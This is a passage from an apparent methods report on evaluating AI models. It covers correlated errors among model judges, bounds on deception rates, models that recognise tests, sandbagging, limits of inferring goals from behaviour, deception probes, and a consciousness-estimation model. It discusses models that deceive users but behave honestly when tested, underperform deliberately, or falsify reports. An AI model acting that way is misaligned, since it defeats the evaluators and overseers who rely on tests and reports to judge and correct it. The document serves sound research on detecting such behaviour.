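An average over K independent judges would have a variance of σ²/K. Setting the two equal and solving for K gives the effective number of judges:

K = M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ).

Five judges with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.67, independent judges. As M grows, K approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation can be worth more than two. The formula is exact only if all the judges' errors have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

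A unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence when the judges' errors are correlated. In the earlier example with 5% deceptive transcripts and judges that are 90% accurate, one flag made deception 32% likely and flags from three independent judges made it 97% likely. Suppose instead that the judges always give the same verdict on half the transcripts, chosen at random, and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.5, and three flags make deception only 46% likely.

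Even the 46% depends on the pattern of errors as well as on ρ. With these error rates, a correlation of 0.5 means that any two judges are both wrong on 5.5% of transcripts, but all three could be wrong on anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. The probability after three flags could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 82%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that pairwise correlations can underestimate how often all the models fail together. For 67 models, the correlations implied that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of a set of mathematics problems. They all failed on 5.2%, though this was only 17 problems. When every model is wrong, a voting rule that must choose among their answers can't recover the right one.

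### How strongly models' errors correlate

Multiple-choice questions let researchers check whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87%. A majority vote among its 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

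*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine judges from seven model families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on judging which of two answers is better. Errors are also correlated when models estimate numbers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities.

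| Source | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
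| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Using judges from different companies seems to reduce shared errors less than one would expect. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement between models from the same company, but also that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even across companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. Among the strongest judges in Hossain and colleagues' study, the average correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

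Mixing strong and weak judges was more effective. The errors of strong judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% on their own. Adding weak judges can give a panel more independent information but make its verdicts worse, because a simple vote counts weak judges as much as strong ones.

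Some of the measured correlation may not reflect shared blind spots. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. If nine models side with a large minority, all nine are counted as wrong. Errors can also coincide because all models tend to fail on difficult items. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the small models' results to measure it, the correlation among strong judges barely changed on one data set and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. None of these studies measured errors in detecting deception, so the laboratory should estimate the correlation from its own 300 human-labelled transcripts.

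### Three judges and no human labels

If judges' errors are independent once the true state of a transcript is known, three judges are enough to estimate the rate of deception without any human labels. Ameur and colleagues give a short derivation. Write a verdict as 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, and let θ be the true rate. A verdict's deviation from its average then consists of J times the deviation of the truth from θ, plus noise that is unrelated between judges. If the laboratory multiplies two judges' deviations and averages over transcripts, the noise drops out and leaves their covariance:

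c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂,

and likewise for the other two pairs. Multiplying all three deviations and averaging gives

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

The unknown J values cancel in the ratio

T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)²/[θ(1 − θ)] = 1/[θ(1 − θ)] − 4.

The laboratory can calculate everything on the left-hand side from the verdicts. For example, if each covariance is 0.0506 and T is 0.0304, the ratio is about 7.1, so θ(1 − θ) is 0.09 and θ is either 10% or 90%. Provided that every judge is better than chance, a positive T means that θ is below 50%, so it must be 10%. Substituting this into the covariances gives each judge a J of 0.75. Two judges wouldn't be enough, because they provide only three observable quantities for five unknowns.

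The method fails when the judges' errors are dependent, because the formula assumes that all agreement between judges comes from the truth. Suppose that the true rate is 9.3% and that three judges have the same error rates as the laboratory's judge but always make the same mistakes. Their verdicts are then identical, so the formula returns 12%, which is how often they call a transcript deceptive, and a J of 1 for each judge, which would mean that they make no errors. If they share half of their errors, in the sense used above, the formula returns 10.5% and a J of 0.90.

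Ameur and colleagues therefore calculate the set of all rates that could have produced the observed covariances and T to within a stated tolerance for dependence. In their simulated example, the true success rate was 52.5%, and the formula for independent judges gave 50.2%. With a tolerance that matched the dependence in the simulation, the set ran from 41.3% to 59.7%. With half that tolerance, it ran from 45.7% to 54.7%, which still contained the true rate but was not guaranteed to.

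The three judges' verdicts can't show how large the tolerance should be, so it has to come from human labels, separate experiments or a range fixed in advance. If none of these is available, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting the result under independence with a curve showing how it changes as the assumed dependence grows. In a second simulation, growing dependence raised the method's average error from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while a randomised human audit of 10% of cases kept it at 1 point or less. A panel is therefore useful mainly for checking how sensitive a result is to dependence between judges, and is a poor substitute for the audit.

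### Models that recognise tests

All the errors so far come from the evaluator's tools, but others depend on the model's own hidden properties. One such property is evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish tests from real use. A model that deceives users but behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test can produce the same test transcripts as a model that never deceives anyone.

Published rates of test recognition depend heavily on how it is measured. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), citing an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test without being asked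 fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only these mentions would have suggested that recognition had become rarer.

Anthropic searched the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing text. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, these signs appeared in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Such mentions are rare in some other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models made them in under 5% of reasoning traces in every condition.

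Anthropic did not publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because the model had often said that it recognised the tests. The set also consisted of many variants of only three scenarios. Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### A range for the true rate of deception

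Suppose that the model recognises a share a of the tests and never deceives in those, while in the others it behaves as it would in ordinary use. If its true rate is θ, the observed rate is (1 − a)θ, and so

θ = observed rate/(1 − a).

Dividing the laboratory's estimate and both ends of its interval by 1 − a gives the following results.

| Share of tests recognised | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
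|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3% | 3.3% to 15.4% |
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 4.1% to 19.3% |
| 0.5 | 18.6% | 6.6% to 30.8% |
| 0.8 | 46.5% | 16.5% to 77.0% |

The laboratory can't measure *a* well, but considers values between 0.2 and 0.5 plausible. Combining the lowest limit for 0.2 with the highest limit for 0.5 gives a range of 4% to 31%. Statisticians call this partial identification. The data and the accepted assumptions fix a range for the estimand, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow it to a point. Even with unlimited transcripts, human labels and judges, an observed rate of 9.3% would be compatible with any true rate from 11.6% to 18.6%. The 31% limit also doesn't account for subtle deception that the scenarios might fail to bring out.

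If the laboratory had observed no deception in n tests, only the n(1 − a) tests that the model failed to recognise would count as evidence. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 3/[n(1 − a)]. With 1,000 tests, that is 0.3% if the model recognises none of them, 0.6% if it recognises half and 3% if it recognises 90%. As a approaches 1, the bound rises to 100% and beyond, where it no longer limits the rate.

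The formula relies on two further assumptions. One is that, if the model had recognised none of the tests, it would have deceived as often in those it did recognise as in the others. That may be wrong, because the most tempting scenarios may also be the most obvious tests. Without this assumption, the true rate over all the scenarios could be anything from the observed rate to the observed rate plus a. If the observed rate is 9.3% and a is 0.5, the upper limit is 59.3%.

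The other assumption is that recognition always prevents deception. A model could recognise a test and behave exactly as before, and the observed rate would then need no correction. It could also behave worse, for example because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) mention this possibility in *EvalDetectBench*. If the model deceived twice as often in the half of the tests that it recognised, the observed 9.3% would correspond to a true rate of 6.2%. The evidence on how much recognition matters is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's recognition of tests changed its behaviour, but also one in which adding or removing explicit mentions of a test had little or no effect on open models' answers. A range of 4% to 31% is therefore reasonable only if the laboratory expects recognition to make its model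 behave better.

### Capability scores as lower bounds

A model's score on problems it solves unaided is a lower bound on its capability, apart from random error and successes due to guessing, memorised answers or cheating. The model may fail problems it could solve because the prompt was unclear, the tools were poor, or it underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognising a test can also raise a score, if the model uses what it knows about the test to cheat.

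The formula for deception also applies to deliberate failure. If the model deliberately fails a fraction *a* of the tests, chosen without regard to difficulty, its true success rate is the observed rate divided by 1 − *a*. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, *a* can be at most 1 minus the observed rate. If the model scores 90%, its true success rate on those tests can be at most 10 percentage points higher, whereas if it scores 20%, the true rate can be up to 80 points higher.

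Under-elicitation is a more ordinary problem, in which an evaluator's methods fail to bring out everything a model can do. Goel and colleagues measured one such gap in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models averaged 75.1% on 15 language tasks before training, and training on correct answers raised this by 11.2 points. Some of that gain may be new learning rather than hidden ability. Even after training, the models had not reached a ceiling, since smaller models correctly answered some questions that the trained ones got wrong. Combining the knowledge of both would have raised the gain to 14.1 points. Better elicitation therefore raises the lower bound on a model's ability but does not establish an upper bound.

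Much simpler choices can cause gaps of similar size. Chen's first grading program misread long-winded answers, and correcting it changed Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 points. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions selected for GPT-4.1 understated other models' ability to recognise tests. Choosing questions for each model improved the results by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing. These gaps come from a few models and tasks, so none can serve as a general margin to add to a score.

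Trying many prompts and reporting only the best result inflates a score, as does publishing only the best variant on a leaderboard. Li and colleagues compared more than 20,000 combinations of questions, so they made their selection using one set of transcripts and checked it on another.

### Measuring and reducing recognition

To calculate a range for the true rate, the laboratory needs plausible values for a, but each way of measuring recognition introduces its own errors. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning usually gives too low a figure, as the results for Opus 4.6 suggest, though this method can work in some cases. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* describes a model trained to write code differently during tests. When the prompt stated outright that it was a test, the model mentioned this in its reasoning in every case that accounted for the difference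 in its code.

Models show more recognition of tests when asked directly. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. This ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's models, the newest did best. They treat such results as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. This bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified.

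These results don't translate directly into a value for *a*. Three leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time on a group of benchmarks. But in another part of the study, with only two questions per transcript, the models also answered "test" for about half of the real coding sessions. Some of the 83% must therefore reflect a general tendency to answer "test" when asked. An evaluator could correct for these false alarms in the same way as for a judge's false alarms, but would need transcripts of real use that match the tests in every other way.

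Such transcripts are hard to obtain. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variance in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written them. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. The effect came mainly from the writing model's style, and less from differences in what users had asked for. Rewriting up to the last nine messages with the model under test did not remove it. The effect therefore also matters for tests that replay real conversations for realism, since the remaining text still comes from another model. Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts from the same family of models where possible. For other cases, they offer a statistical adjustment that removes part of the bias.

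Researchers can look for test recognition in a model's internal activations instead of asking the model, but these methods need cases in which someone knows whether the model recognised the test. Donnelly and colleagues created such cases by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test. They then tried ten simple classifiers and two other kinds of method on its activations. None reliably identified the marked cases.

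The symbol may explain part of that failure. When the instructions told the model that it was being evaluated, the symbol appeared in 94% of answers on one set of harmful requests but in only 6% and 0.4% on two sets of tasks for AI agents. The model could hardly have missed a direct statement, so the symbol is a poor proxy for recognition in the agent tasks. If the comparison included many cases where the model recognised the test but the symbol did not appear, even a perfect detector of recognition would have scored badly.

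Evaluators can also try to reduce recognition by changing the activations associated with it, a technique called steering, and then repeat the tests. If the rate of deception rises, recognition was probably hiding some of it. But steering alters the model and may affect deception in other ways. It may also fail to prevent all recognition. Suppose the true rate is 15.5% and the model recognises 40% of the tests, which gives the observed 9.3%. If steering prevents recognition in only half of those tests, the observed rate rises to 12.4%, still about three points too low.

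## Inferring goals and inner states from the evidence

The last step in the laboratory's diagram is to infer something about the model from how often it behaves in a certain way, for example that it aims to mislead users. Unlike labelling, this step has no calibration set, because no ordinary model's goals are known for certain, so nobody can measure how often the inference is wrong. The closest substitute for a calibration set is a model in which researchers have planted a goal.

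### One behaviour, opposite goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its actions. It represents the goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the behaviour as a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The evaluator knows π and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

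Suppose the laboratory's model often has to choose between telling a customer about a product's defect and hiding it, and always hides the defect. At least three pairs fit this behavior.

| How the model chooses | Reward for hiding | Reward for telling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Hides |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Hides |
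| Hides out of habit, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Hides |

A model that values hiding and plans well behaves exactly like one that values telling and always defeats its own aims. More observations don't help, because these combinations of values and planning lead to the same behavior in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward. Observing an agent in more environments can resolve some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not necessarily this one.

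The pairs give the same predictions about the present model, but the choice between them could matter after further training. If training made the model better at getting what it values, a model that values hiding defects would go on hiding them, while one that values disclosing them would start to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that learn what people want in order to help them. A system that mistook −R for R would work against the person it was meant to help.

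Preferring the simplest explanation would not rule out the self-defeating model, even if that model seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program for the pair (p, R) needs only a short addition to reverse the reward and make the planner reverse it back, so the original and reversed pairs are about equally complex. The habit in the table is among the simplest explanations, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person's values and biases is probably much longer, so evaluators who preferred simplicity would reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is more complex, and they support this with informal arguments, such as that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

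Two pairs that are "about equally complex" may still differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so if the reversal takes ten bits, the straightforward pair is 1,024 times as probable as its opposite. However, program lengths depend on the programming language, and the evaluator would have to defend the choice of language. The same prior would also favour a habit over a long, realistic account of goals.

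The remaining option is to add assumptions about goals or planning that can't be learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is noisy rationality, the assumption that the agent chooses better actions more often. Other researchers estimate specific biases, such as short-sightedness, together with the agent's preferences.

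An AI system's training does not settle what the system values, even though developers reward it for success, because training rewards behaviour. A model that values hiding earns exactly the same rewards in training as a model that values telling but acts against that value.

### When the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

With two actions, noisy rationality gives the same S-shaped curve as educational testing:

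P(hide) = σ(β × [R(hide) − R(tell)]),

where β measures how reliably the model chooses the better action. If the model hides the defect 88% of the time, β times the difference in reward must be about 2. The difference is then 2 if β is 1, 0.5 if β is 4, and −2 if β is −1. The data determine only the product. An evaluator who is sure that β is positive can infer which action the model prefers, but can't compare the strength of two models' preferences without knowing β for each.

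A systematic bias can cause a worse error. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who walks across a grid to a reward at the bottom. An evaluator who assumes noisy rationality concludes that this reward can't be much smaller than another reward at the top. But if the person plans no more than four steps ahead, they never considered the top reward. In simulations, assuming the wrong model of behaviour reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than differences between types of irrationality did.

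Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed model of an agent's behaviour is almost right. They measure the model's error by a divergence that is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a bad case exists for any data set and any tolerance, however small. In that case, the agent's behaviour stays within the tolerance of the assumed model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs an agent that strongly favours the exact actions in the data set over nearly identical ones. Hong and colleagues consider such an agent unlikely in practice.

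Their positive result is a limit on the expected error:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average divergence between actual and assumed behaviour across the situations the agent encounters. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action responds to the reward parameters. The result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action more attractive again. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.08 on average, and the typical error is at most about 0.28. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error but lowers the limit on the typical error by only 29%.

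In experiments with grid worlds and a simulated moon landing, including some with data from real people, small errors in the assumed behaviour did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. These results are a good reason to improve models of behaviour, but the laboratory can't derive an error bar from them. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the true reward, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. To calculate D, an evaluator would also have to know what the assumed model predicts at the true reward, which is unknown.

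Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study both problems for three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimisation, noisy rationality, and a version in which the agent also acts as randomly as it can. For each, they work out which reward functions would lead to the same behaviour, and exactly how far an agent may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They do not expect either problem to disappear, since no realistic model of behaviour will be completely accurate.

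Skalse and Abate add that how much an error matters depends on what the inferred reward function is used for. Someone who only wants to copy an expert driver can accept a wrong reward function if it leads to good driving, but a laboratory that wants to know why its model deceives people can't accept a wrong one.

### Beliefs and goals of language models

These results were developed mainly for human behaviour, and language models are harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) starts from the idea that beliefs and desires together explain actions, so knowing two of the three helps an observer infer the third. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants something such as food or safety and work out its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain.

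A model's apparent beliefs can also change with its instructions. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity, and concluded that the instruction may have changed what it believed about itself. In that case, "I am Qwen" would be a mistake rather than a lie. By contrast, with prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

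In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about the agent's posture and gaze. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, although the model may have treated the exercise as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model to guess who would write a given prompt, its most common answers for parts of MASK included AI safety researchers and machine-learning engineers. It seldom gave those answers for prompts from real applications.

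Even a false statement outside a role-play need not be strategic. Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to create a false belief to achieve something. They contrast it with a conditioned response, such as a dog whining at the door because whining has previously got it into the garden. They also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have been concealing the bias deliberately or have just acquired a habit of writing critically about those applicants.

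The laboratory estimates that its model deceives users in 9.3% of the test conversations. If its human labels record only whether the model misled the user, anywhere from none to all of those conversations could involve strategic deception. The laboratory could narrow this range by rerunning the scenarios with a user who clearly already knows the truth. If the model repeats the falsehood, a fixed response is the better explanation. If it stops, it may be taking the user's beliefs into account, or it may have learned to react to particular words in the prompt. Varying how the user reveals this knowledge would help distinguish these two explanations.

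Actions are better evidence than words. Smith and colleagues point out that when a chatbot contradicts itself, evaluators cannot tell from the statements which one it believes. If an AI agent says it has not read a file and then uses the file's contents, the contradiction is easier to interpret. Even then, evaluators have to rule out simple errors, such as the agent losing track of an earlier step.

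### Probes for deception

Since behaviour leaves much about a model's goals and inner states uncertain, researchers also look inside the model. A deception probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether the model is being deceptive. Training one requires labelled examples, which researchers often get by instructing a model to lie or placing it in a fictional role. They then hope that the probe will recognise strategic deception. The training label is therefore a proxy for strategic deception, and since evidence is not transitive, a signal that reliably indicates instructed lies need not indicate strategic ones.

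Researchers usually summarize a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive case higher than a random honest one. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified reports by AI agents. The probe catches 56.8% of the falsified runs at a threshold that falsely flags 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that falsely flags 1%.

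The false-alarm rate is measured per turn, but the detection rate is measured per run. Suppose an honest run has ten turns, false alarms are independent, and one flagged turn flags the whole run. The 2% false-alarm rate per turn then becomes 18% per run, so the probe's J is about 0.39 despite its high AUROC. If 9.3% of runs were falsified, only about a quarter of the flagged runs would be falsified ones.

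*AgentDecept* replayed Gemini's runs through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied its probe to that model's activations rather than Gemini's. This can reveal that a text looks deceptive to a second model, which is useful for auditing, but it can't provide direct evidence of an intention inside Gemini.

Results also vary with the model and the details of the method. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a probe based on that question had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.68 for one small Qwen model and 0.93 for a larger one, which correspond to J values of 0.36 and 0.86. The researchers also tried to reproduce an earlier probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and succeeded only when they followed the code where it appeared to differ from the published description. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual words and word fragments instead of the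 average score of each answer, so the intended false-alarm rate of 1% did not apply to whole answers.

A probe may recognise a writing style instead of deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were very fragile when the data changed. Training on varied styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983. But if every training example is an instructed lie, adding more styles doesn't provide examples of strategic deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies role-play as another source of failures.

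To see how much the missing labels matter, suppose the laboratory applies a probe that catches 57% of instructed lies and flags 2% of honest transcripts. If it flags 5% of the new transcripts, the Rogan-Gladen formula estimates that 0.03/0.55, or 5.5%, of them are deceptive. If the probe catches only 10% of strategic deception, the estimate rises to 0.03/0.08, or 37.5%. If honest role-play triggers the probe often enough to raise its false-alarm rate to 5%, there may be no strategic deception. More unlabeled transcripts wouldn't narrow this range, because they wouldn't show which of these error rates is right.

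The model's written reasoning can supply some labels, because a stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence. In 2025, Smith and colleagues considered this method sound for the models of the time, which struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning. But the method labels deception as honest whenever the model does not write down its plan, so a detector could score perfectly while missing every such case. Smith and colleagues claim that nobody yet has the examples needed to find out whether probes will fail on strategic deception.

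### The Digital Consciousness Model

The Digital Consciousness Model estimates the probability that a system is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. Nobody can check this directly in another system, and experts don't agree on what would count as evidence for it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), by researchers led by Rethink Priorities, describes how the model's chain of estimates works.

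The model's lowest level has 206 indicators, such as whether the system can judge its own competence before it attempts a task. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each one. The indicators provide evidence about 20 broader features, such as self-modelling and intelligence, mostly through an intermediate level of subfeatures. Thirteen stances then determine how strongly each feature counts for or against consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which links consciousness to a central store that makes information available throughout the system. Others are more informal, such as the view that consciousness is likely in anything that resembles a living organism. Each stance produces a probability, and the model combines the 13 results.

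Every system starts with a prior probability of 1/6, or odds of 0.2. Each stance treats a feature as an imperfect test for consciousness. The strength of the evidence from finding a feature is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often conscious systems have the feature than non-conscious ones do. This equals the test's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The laboratory measured its judge's sensitivity and specificity on labelled transcripts, but Shiller and colleagues had to set theirs by judgement, using the literature and expert advice. In their scheme, finding a feature that has "moderate" support and is "moderately" rare in non-conscious systems gives a ratio of about 2.4.

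They applied the model to language models from around 2024, chickens, humans and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the median results with the prior of 1/6.

| System | Lowest stance | Highest stance | All stances, equal weights | Overall likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4.6 |
| 2024 language models | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
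| ELIZA | – | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

For the language models, the evidence raised the probability of consciousness on four stances and lowered it on nine. The highest result, 0.57, came from the stance that links consciousness to cognitive complexity. The lowest, 0.02, came from two stances, one based on similarity to living organisms and the other on electromagnetic fields. Shiller and colleagues conclude that the evidence is against consciousness in these models but not decisive. They reject the reading that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because that figure depends on a largely arbitrary prior.

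If the overall ratio of 0.43 applied at every prior, a prior of 10% would give about 5%, a prior of 50% about 30%, and a prior of 90% about 79%. These figures are approximations because the model combines the results of separate stances. For example, if two stances gave 2% and 57% at a prior of 1/6, their average would be 30%, and the evidence would appear to favour consciousness. At a prior of 50%, the same likelihood ratios would give 9% and 87%, which average 48%, and the evidence would appear to count slightly against it. In the published tests, the direction of the overall result and the order of the four systems stayed the same at every prior tried, which averaging alone doesn't guarantee.

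The weights given to the stances matter just as much. Thirteen experts rated each stance's plausibility from 0 to 10, and using their average ratings as weights again gave 0.08 for the language models. This agreement is weak evidence that the choice of weights doesn't matter, because the average ratings imply weights of between 3% and 11%, close to the 7.7% each stance gets under equal weighting. Individual experts disagreed much more, rating the stance based on similarity to living organisms anywhere from 0 to 9. Someone who accepted only that stance would get 2%, while someone who accepted only cognitive complexity would get 57%.

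The 8% is also a median of widely spread results. Four stances gave results above the prior, including the one at 57%, so the average of the 13 stance results must be at least about 9%. The average is arguably more relevant to deciding on precautions, because it reflects how high the higher results are.

Errors can also combine in the lower levels. The model assumes that the indicators of each feature or subfeature are conditionally independent. Three indicators with a likelihood ratio of 2.4 each would multiply the odds by 13.8 if they were independent, but by only 2.4 if they all measured the same ability. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge this risk of double-counting but expect the intermediate levels to limit it, because many indicators of one ability can at most establish that the ability is present.

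The likelihood ratios are another source of uncertainty. When the researchers replaced the nine grades of evidence with five, the result for humans under global workspace theory fell from about 0.80 to about 0.4, though the direction and order of the results remained broadly similar. The researchers have no ground truth, so they check whether the model gives plausible results for familiar systems. It distinguishes humans from ELIZA, but it could still be wrong about language models, which combine human-like conversation with a very different physical structure.

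### Converging evidence and conditional claims

One response to this uncertainty is to collect different kinds of evidence and check whether they agree. Suppose the laboratory gives a 5% probability to the claim that its model deceives strategically. It then obtains four results that support the claim, from behaviour, altered scenarios, written reasoning and a probe, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the results are independent, the combined ratio is 81 and the probability rises to 81%. If all four depend on labels from the same judge and together provide no more information than one of them would, the probability rises only to 14%.

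Agreement between methods can therefore justify a conclusion about an inner state, but only if the methods have different weaknesses and the rival explanations predict different results. Strategic deception and a fixed habit meet the second condition because they predict different behaviour when a lie can no longer work. The condition fails when one explanation is that a model values hiding information and acts on that value, and the other is that it values telling but always acts against its values. Both predict the same behaviour, so every behavioural observation has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between them, and collecting more observations cannot favour either one.

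This is less troubling if, as Smith and colleagues hold, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. They add that there may be no deeper fact about which of two equally predictive descriptions is true. On that view, the laboratory can use the simpler description of its model. This is reasonable for predicting the present model, but not necessarily for predicting a successor whose planning has changed.

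The more cautious position is to report only ranges or claims that depend on stated assumptions. Shiller and colleagues come close to this, tentatively endorsing comparisons between systems but not the probabilities themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful, and suggest that with a few minimal assumptions, enough data might determine the rest. The two positions are compatible if the assumptions remain part of the conclusion. The laboratory could then defend a claim such as "If this model generally acts in ways that serve its aims, and if it took the scenarios seriously, it sometimes aims to mislead users." To support this, it would need to find that the model stops deceiving when a lie can't work, however the scenario conveys that. Without those assumptions, the transcripts support claims about the model's behavior but not about its aims.

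## Testing the whole pipeline on models with planted properties

To test a whole pipeline, researchers can train a model to have a hidden property and give it to evaluators who don't know what the property is. The evaluators then run every stage, from the first test prompt to the written conclusion. Repeating this with many models shows how often the pipeline finds the planted property, which is its sensitivity. The set should also include models with no planted property, because otherwise a pipeline that flags every model would get a perfect score. Including them also shows how often the pipeline correctly reports that nothing was planted, which is its specificity.

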